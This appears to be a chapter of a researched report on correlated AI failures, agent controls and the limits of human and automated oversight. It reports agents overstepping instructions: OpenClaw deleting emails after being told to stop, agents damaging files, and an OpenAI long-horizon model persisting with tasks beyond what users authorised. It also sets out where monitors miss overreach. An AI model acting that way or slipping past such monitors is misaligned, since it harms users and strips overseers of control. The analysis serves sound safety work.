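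*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a later test, found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the majority vote was wrong even though some model had given the correct answer.

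Statisticians express this loss as an effective number. If *N* systems have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined judgement is worth about as much as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Extra copies hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.5 here.

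*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that researchers must decide how similar models ought to be before calling them too similar, and that the answer also depends on which models and questions they choose. This objection applies strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. With this measure, two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no misconception. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

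*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The questions' difficulty explains why every model failed, but not why the models so often chose the same one of nine wrong options. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share averaged about 60%, and was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across questions.

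The right comparison depends on the use. A company that has several models vote should compare them with independent voters, because voting relies on independence. If it wants to know whether models treat job applicants worse than people do, it should compare the models with human recruiters, who also share prejudices.

### Refused by one, refused by all

The woman whose bank blocked her payment for a wedding ring could try a card from another bank. If that bank used the same model, it would probably block the payment too.

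Researchers have mostly studied this problem in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines how it affects employers. When firms judge applicants differently, one may hire a good applicant whom another has underrated, but if they share an algorithm, they all overlook the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) looks at the harm to applicants, since a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects someone for one job may shut that person out of every job.

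Kim and colleagues tested both concerns in simulations with real CVs and job descriptions. In the first, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms use one model, they interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each of 20 firms used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% still got no interview. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, and 20 sensible human recruiters would also reject many of the same CVs.

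In the second, more reassuring simulation, 30 firms each filled one vacancy from 60 applicants, so 30 people got jobs whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used the same model, the successful applicants received several offers and ended up in jobs they liked better. Applying to more firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms chose at random. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from five companies, even though these made more similar errors than a random mix, so accuracy mattered more than variety.

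This reassurance depends on the number of vacancies being fixed, so a firm that rejects one applicant has to hire another. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan or blocks a payment doesn't have to approve another in its place.

### When everyone depends on one provider

Companies that rent the same model also share its outages. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI customers had about half an hour of errors and delays. According to OpenAI (2026), an automatic safeguard had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the system carried out all the queued changes at once, which took many computers out of service together.

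Two incidents in July also caused a second round of disruption. On 23 July, a supplier's maintenance system wrongly removed network routes. OpenAI reports that after service had begun to recover, the supplier's automatic protection against hostile traffic started dropping legitimate traffic. The disruption lasted almost seven hours in all. Two days later, engineers reversed a faulty configuration within an hour, but OpenAI explains that a fault in the deployment system then let an automated process install it again.

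A second provider helps only if it stays up when the first one fails. Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, they will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each one's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both rent from, the figure rises to almost nine hours.

Such overlaps may already occur. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning, while Microsoft's Azure cloud also had problems. dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) mentions speculation about a link but no confirmation. Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* quotes Anthropic as saying it had identified the cause of its own errors, without naming it.

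A decline in a model's quality is harder to detect than an outage, because customers may blame the bad answers on their own instructions or bad luck. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the system sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. After a routine change on 29 August in how the system distributed traffic, that share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of those who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Users sent there once were likely to be sent there again, so the fault affected some people much more than others.

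Anthropic began investigating only in late August and released the first fix on 4 September. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints were confusing because the three faults had different symptoms, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

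In spring 2026, three product changes made Claude Code worse again, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and announced the change in the product. On 26 March, it tried to save money and time by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug deleted it on every turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, then removed it four days later after a broader test showed a 3% drop in performance.

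These changes did not affect companies whose software called the models directly through Anthropic's API. In the 2025 incident, Amazon's cloud customers were also less affected than Anthropic's direct customers, as misrouting on Amazon's service peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. So two companies can use a model with the same name and get different quality, depending on how they access it.

A customer can watch for such changes by running the same test every morning. Suppose the clothing site keeps 200 listings with known answers, of which its model normally gets 190 right. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the score will drop to about 180, which is unlikely to be chance. The test costs about 4 cents a day at 0.02 cents a listing. Reusing the same listings is fine because the test is meant to detect a change, not to prove a low error rate. But if a fault affects only 16% of requests and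 lowers their accuracy to 80%, the score will drop by about five, which could easily be chance on any one day.

### The flash crash

Systems that share a model or provider can fail together. Automated systems can also cause trouble by reacting to one another, even when each follows its own rules correctly. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US stock prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes.

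The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

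That rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, but then they began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

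This trading increased the volume without adding lasting demand. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the rule would require 2,700 sales in the next. If traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the rule would require 5,400, just as real buyers were becoming scarce. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-Mini had fallen by about 5%.

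At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the E-Mini's price steadied and soon began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. Blaming any one program would overlook the feedback between programs. The fund company's program might have done little harm in a market where volume was a good guide to demand.

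### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of its own software alone. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The old code, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old signal for starting Power Peg. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

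When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received the signal, started Power Peg and kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

Knight had several chances to stop this. Its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and people generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for switching off the faulty system. Going back to an earlier version is usually a sensible response to a fault, but when engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers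 while Knight was still trading, Power Peg started running on all eight.

### What regulators required

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to the market, and to block any that exceed set limits on price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take the firm past its overall financial limit. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that these controls comply with the rule.

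The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, after a review that mostly listed existing controls and did not cover what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

A limit stops individual orders, while a kill switch disconnects a whole system. One of Knight's trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they lost too much, but the system that failed had nothing similar. The SEC found that engineers also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

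Trading halts apply to the whole market. American exchanges introduced them after the 1987 crash, and the five-second pause in 2010 was a small, automatic version. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction, in which buyers and sellers submit their orders before trading restarts at one price, so nobody gains by being a millisecond faster. They prefer this to taxing rapid trading because they expect traders to pass the tax on to everyone else.

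### When language models trade

Language models bring correlated judgement into markets as well as speed. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten agents running on the same model traded in a prediction market on the answers to questions. Markets normally gain from combining what different people know, but this one was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5.2 points, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is too small to show that the market reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it improved it. All the agents were right together or wrong together far more often than independent traders would be.

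Investment firms could run into the same problem. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and review one another's work. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one model, their apparent variety could be "a single hidden bet", but it doesn't measure this risk. Because the agents use different mathematical methods, the risk lies mainly in how they judge the results. The paper recommends mixing models from several companies and including some methods that use no language model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that including those methods will help more, since accurate models tend to share errors even when different companies make them.

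Feedback could arise when agents set prices for goods, a case the prediction market doesn't cover. Suppose two websites sell a discontinued coffee grinder for $20. One site's agent always charges 1% less than its rival. The other site has better reviews, so its agent always charges 25% more. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and after 20 rounds the grinder costs about $1,400. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model might flag that price as absurd. But if both sites used the same model, they would rely on the same judgement to stop the increases in time.

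### Which controls work for agents

A company can use most of the market access rule's checks on its own agents, because the checks apply before an action leaves the firm. The payment tool that rejects anything over $50 is one example. But Knight's case shows why limits on single actions aren't enough. If a shop has 1,000 refund agents and each can pay out $50 a minute, a shared fault could cost $50,000 a minute without any payment exceeding the $50 limit. A cap of $20,000 an hour across all the agents would stop the payments in 24 seconds.

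Comparing a system's inputs with its outputs also takes little computation. A program that compared the 212 orders entering Knight's system with the millions leaving it would have detected the fault almost at once. A shop can compare the number of refunds with the number of customers who asked for one. These checks don't need a language model, so they won't repeat a model's misreadings.

A kill switch for agents has to work outside the model, for example by cancelling their logins. Telling an agent to stop may fail, as it did when OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's emails. Somebody also has to decide beforehand who may use the switch and what happens to half-finished work. Stopping a refund agent delays some refunds, but stopping a fraud detector means the bank must either approve all payments or block them all.

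Restarting agents needs as much care as stopping them. If a thousand café agents restart after a two-day halt and carry out everything in their queues, the dairy will receive two days of old orders along with the new ones. OpenAI's March outage began in a similar way, and the company said afterwards that it was working on safeguards against releasing a long queue all at once. The software should discard outdated requests and restart the agents a few at a time.

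Market-wide halts are much harder to copy. The Chicago exchange could stop trading in the E-Mini because every order for it passed through the exchange's computers, but the pause did not cover the individual shares that went on falling. Agents send emails, fill in forms and buy things on thousands of unrelated websites, and no organisation can see or halt all of it.

Some organisations could limit a shared mistake. A payment network could hold unusual purchases, and a marketplace could block an agent, as Amazon has done with Muse. A model provider could suspend a faulty model for every customer at once, but this would also stop agents that were working well and cause a shared outage. The provider may also not know that a thousand ordinary-looking milk orders are wrong.

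The dairy is better placed to notice because it knows how much milk its customers usually buy. If the total suddenly doubles, it can hold all new orders and phone a few cafés to ask whether they meant to order that much.

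## Oversight when people cannot read every decision

The dairy puts a person in charge of the agents' decisions when it phones a few cafés about a suspicious order. It could also do this at other times, by holding every order until the café's owner confirms it or by checking last month's deliveries for milk that nobody wanted.

Human oversight therefore comes in three kinds. With approval, the system acts only after a person agrees. With monitoring, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With auditing, people examine decisions after the system has carried them out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual names for a similar division: a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "over the loop". The person over the loop also sets the system's objectives.

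Approval can prevent any mistake that the approver recognises, but it delays every action and takes the most attention. Monitoring takes less attention, but it works only if the watcher notices the trouble and can stop it in time. Summer Yue noticed at once that OpenClaw was deleting her emails, but she could not stop it from her phone. An audit comes too late to prevent mistakes, but people can still use it to recover a wrong refund or find a pattern that no single case would show.

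### Eighty-three reviewers

Suppose a payment company makes a million automated decisions a day and escalates 1% of them to people, who spend three minutes on each. The 10,000 cases take 500 hours a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the company needs about 83 reviewers, not counting holidays and sick leave. At $30 an hour, the reviews cost $15,000 a day, or 1.5 cents for every decision the system makes. That is 75 times the price of a model call at 0.02 cents. Reviewing all one million decisions would take more than 8,000 reviewers.

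Staffing also has to allow for weeks when more cases are escalated. If unusual Christmas shopping raises the escalation rate to 1.5%, 5,000 extra cases arrive every day, and after a week 35,000 are waiting. The reviewers could clear the extra cases by spending two minutes on each case instead of three. A manager will be tempted to choose this because a chart of the backlog doesn't show how hurried the reviews are.

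Each reviewer sees 120 cases a day. If about 9% of them are fraud, as in the earlier example of payment alarms, a reviewer who released every payment without reading the case would be right 91% of the time. The company therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could find out by slipping in cases with known answers. Five a day per reviewer would add about 4% to the work.

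### Does oversight have to weaken as volume grows?

These numbers suggest a general argument:

1. Cheap inference lets the number of automated decisions grow much faster than the number of people who review them.
2. The share of decisions that a person examines therefore falls.
3. Oversight is only as strong as the share of decisions that a person examines.
4. So oversight weakens as volume grows.

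The claim about growth is hard to dispute. If the payment company went from one million decisions a day to ten million, it would pay $1,800 a day more for inference at 0.02 cents a call. To keep reviewing 1% of decisions, it would need about 750 more reviewers, who would cost $135,000 a day. This is possible, but few companies would pay for it. Better tools could let each reviewer handle more cases, but probably not ten times as many.

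Most replies deny that oversight depends on the share of decisions people read. One is that reviewers should read the riskiest cases. If the riskiest 1% of payments account for half of the potential losses, 83 people can check the payments behind that half. But if volume grows to ten million payments a day, the same staff can read only the riskiest 0.1%. The share of potential losses they cover then falls, though more slowly than the share of payments they read. The company also has to know which cases are risky. Rabanser and colleagues found that the confidence most agents reported on airline tasks was no better than chance at identifying them. The amount of money at stake and whether the action can be undone are safer guides.

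Random audits scale better in one respect, because their precision depends almost entirely on sample size. If 3,000 random checks turn up no errors, the error rate is probably below one in a thousand, whether the company makes a million decisions a day or a hundred million. But that rate would still allow up to 1,000 errors a day at the lower volume and up to 100,000 at the higher one. To keep the same limit on daily errors, the company would have to increase the sample along with the volume.

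Another approach is to have models monitor the decisions, since a second call costs as little as the first. This works to the extent that the monitor is accurate and its alarms don't need human review. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of actions raises 4,000 false alarms per million actions, which would take 200 hours to review at three minutes each.

The argument is therefore right about human reading and about how much harm a fixed audit can rule out. It is wrong about control in general, because a spending limit works as well on the millionth payment as on the first. It also overstates the reliability of human review by assuming that people properly examine the cases they do receive.

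### When approval becomes routine

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company describes a growing "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most of the requests may deserve approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving.

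Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people notice bad requests by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

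Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

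More information clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether the summary of the consequence helped beyond the log. After adjustment, the difference could range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the best interface, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. These volunteers saw six unsafe requests in about twenty minutes, which is an easier job than most real reviewers have, since real reviewers may see one bad request in hundreds and have to stay alert for months.

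People could save their attention by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, and others left the decisions to a model. The rest wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

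The standing rules gave the weakest protection. Based on Yan's figures, they blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with roughly 60% for separate approvals and 54% for the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably reduce the total time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Because the three designs differed in several ways, the experiment can't explain why people with rules approved more.

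Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, probably contributes. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected wrong ones less often when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer with 120 cases a day faces the same temptation if releasing a payment takes one click and blocking it requires a written reason.

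The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much less bias or none. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves. It also cites a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits, so a company can't assume that its reviewers will keep treating a model's advice as they did at first.

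### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each action and monitor the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work done between one user message and the next. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent and step in when something needs redirecting.

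This is plausible, but the interruptions aren't evidence that users catch dangerous actions. In Anthropic's breakdown, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People also can't interrupt actions they aren't watching, and human involvement falls as tasks get more complex. When customers ran their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex tasks.

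AI agents have damaged files after users turned off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, a prompt had shown a command without its effect, so even a careful reader might have approved it. Some reports involved both problems. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

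### The 1.2-second review

A well-known example of routine approval involves doctors and software much simpler than a language model. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to review claims. The software compares each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

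Doing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At three minutes each, it would have taken 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 60 doctors over the two months.

The viability formula explains why an insurer would want such a system. Former executives said that a conventional denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost Cigna less than denying it. Signing denials in batches reduced the cost of review to almost nothing, which made small claims worth denying. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

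Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna calls the press coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, and that the software pays 94% of the claims automatically. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and a patient treated within Cigna's network shouldn't receive a bill. Cigna also says that the system only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right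 that nothing in the process resembles a modern AI model. The 94% figure helps show how many patients PxDx affects, but not how carefully doctors examined the other 6% of claims.

State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers then raised concerns, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a judge let part of the case continue. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reasons that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm, but the court had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage. It also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny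 health claims* reports that accusations of unfair competition and breach of Cigna's duties to its members went forward. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable, running to March 2027, for arguing whether the case can cover other patients. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The doctors' duties are a question for the law on automated decisions.

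If the former employees are right, automation bias is a poor explanation of what happened. The doctors didn't see the patients' files, so even an attentive doctor would have had nothing to check the software against. Training them to resist the software's advice would have changed little unless they also had the files and time to read them.

### What current products ask about

Makers of consumer agents try to save people's attention for actions with serious consequences, and they put some actions off limits altogether. Anthropic draws these lines differently in two of its products:

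| Product | Asks first | Off limits even with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Duet | Sending messages, paying, signing, deleting | Some high-risk actions, such as trading securities and moving money between accounts |
| Claude's browser extension, working from an approved plan | Sensitive steps, such as downloading a file | Purchases, trades, new accounts, permanent deletion |

The details for Duet come from IBTimes Australia, and those for the extension come from Anthropic's guide. Gemini Spark and Meta's Muse also ask before they spend money or send email. According to Shivam, a Meta system called Sentinel monitors Muse's behaviour.

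Anthropic thus lets Claude buy things in Duet but not in the extension. Part of the reason may be that Duet pays with a virtual card that hides the user's real payment details. A tired user can't click through a complete ban, but users of the extension have to make every purchase by hand.

The extension lets the user approve a whole plan before Claude starts, and Claude has to ask again before departing from it. This replaces dozens of prompts with one, but the user must judge the plan without knowing what the agent will find. The extension can also have permission to act freely on a particular website, though Anthropic says it still asks before certain protected actions.

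Users can often turn off an agent's default requests for approval. Claude can now send replies from a user's Gmail account, and 9to5Google notes that the user decides whether it needs approval each time. Many people will presumably turn off approval after many harmless replies. Anthropic's main apps let users set different permissions for different actions, so a user can always allow Claude to read the calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic concedes that repeated prompts become a problem when a task takes dozens of actions.

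### Limits that need no attention

A limit in the software works even when nobody is watching. If an agent can spend at most $50 a day and its owner reads the card statement once a month, she can lose at most about $1,500 between statements, however badly the agent chooses what to buy. The largest possible loss is the limit multiplied by the time between checks, so halving either one halves that loss.

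Rate limits do the same for actions that cost no money. An agent that starts sending nonsense to customers at eight on Friday evening can run for 60 hours before the office opens on Monday. At 20 emails an hour, it could send 1,200. A cap of 50 per calendar day would limit it to 200 from Friday to Monday. That would still be embarrassing, but staff could apologise to each customer individually.

Making actions reversible or delaying them gives people time to find mistakes. A mail program can keep deleted messages in a bin for 30 days, and a bank can hold payments to new recipients for a day. This period has to be longer than the interval between checks. If an owner looks at her payments once a week, a one-day hold will usually end before she sees the payment.

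Owners can also use reversibility to decide which actions need their approval. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its models are irreversible. At that rate, an owner who approves only irreversible actions would review eight of every 1,000. If each approval takes 33 seconds, as with the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, those eight would take under five minutes, compared with about nine hours for all 1,000. This estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and nearly half of them came from software work, where changes are unusually easy to undo. An agent that mainly writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

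*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a list of harmless actions, and sends only the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that the approval prompt show whether the action can be undone, which few people could work out from a line of code.

Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off so that the agent cannot do lasting damage outside it, and let the agent act there without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly.

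Limits don't stop an agent from making bad decisions within them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. An agent can also offend a loyal client with one polite-looking email without exceeding any limit, and only a review of the email's content would catch it.

### What automated monitors miss

Claude Code's auto mode uses another model, instead of a person, to review the agent's actions. Simple rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's own project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews all other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. The model first gives a quick one-word answer, erring towards blocking. If that answer is to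 block, it reasons through the case more carefully.

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages:

| | False alarms among 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real cases of overreach | Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful second look removes most of the false alarms but also some of the correct ones. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, then over a million actions it would prevent about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 100 more dangerous actions. That tradeoff is good for someone writing a website but might be terrible for someone managing a hospital's records.

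The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It is still the more informative figure, because those cases were things Claude had actually tried to do. They therefore reflect any tendency of the monitor to share the agent's misjudgements, which invented cases may not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

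When auto mode flags an action, it blocks it and lets the agent look for a safer way instead of alerting a person every time, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, it stops and prompts the user. If the agent is running without a user to prompt, the program ends. An overnight job stopped this way is left unfinished, which is normally better than finishing it in a way its owner would have forbidden.

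Anthropic says the monitor is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the prompts, but arguably a step back for those who read each one carefully. The experiments suggest that few people read them that carefully. In Yan's study, the model blocked nearly as many overreaching actions as people did when they reviewed each action separately.

Hossain and colleagues built a different kind of monitor, which records where each file's contents came from. When the agent asked to send report.csv, the monitor could connect that file to the raw invoices. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With permission to block actions by itself, it reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, though it disrupted legitimate work slightly. The 11% it missed and Anthropic's 17% come from different tests, so they don't show which monitor is better.

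### Pausing a long-running model

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to an unacceptable result. OpenAI encountered this problem with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes persisted with a task in ways its users hadn't authorised, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Earlier tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

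It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks each session from start to finish. If the monitor detects a possible boundary violation, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether the work should continue. The user only has to review the sessions that are flagged, but each review may require understanding days of work.

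OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The first version of the safeguards interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

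OpenAI does not report miss or false-alarm rates. Situations that helped shape the safeguards are also an easier test than new ones would be. Pausing the model was easier than most pauses would be, because it was in limited use inside one company and no other business depended on it.

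## Who answers for an automated decision

Pausing a model prevents new mistakes, but someone still has to deal with the ones it has already made. That raises four questions, which can each have a different answer: who caused the harm, who is legally liable for it, who must explain the decision, and who can put it right. Suppose a phone company records an unpaid bill against the wrong customer, a credit agency's software lowers her score as a result, and a bank refuses her a loan. The phone company caused the harm, the bank made the decision, and only the agency can explain the score, so she may have to write to all three.

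### An agent buys a dozen eggs

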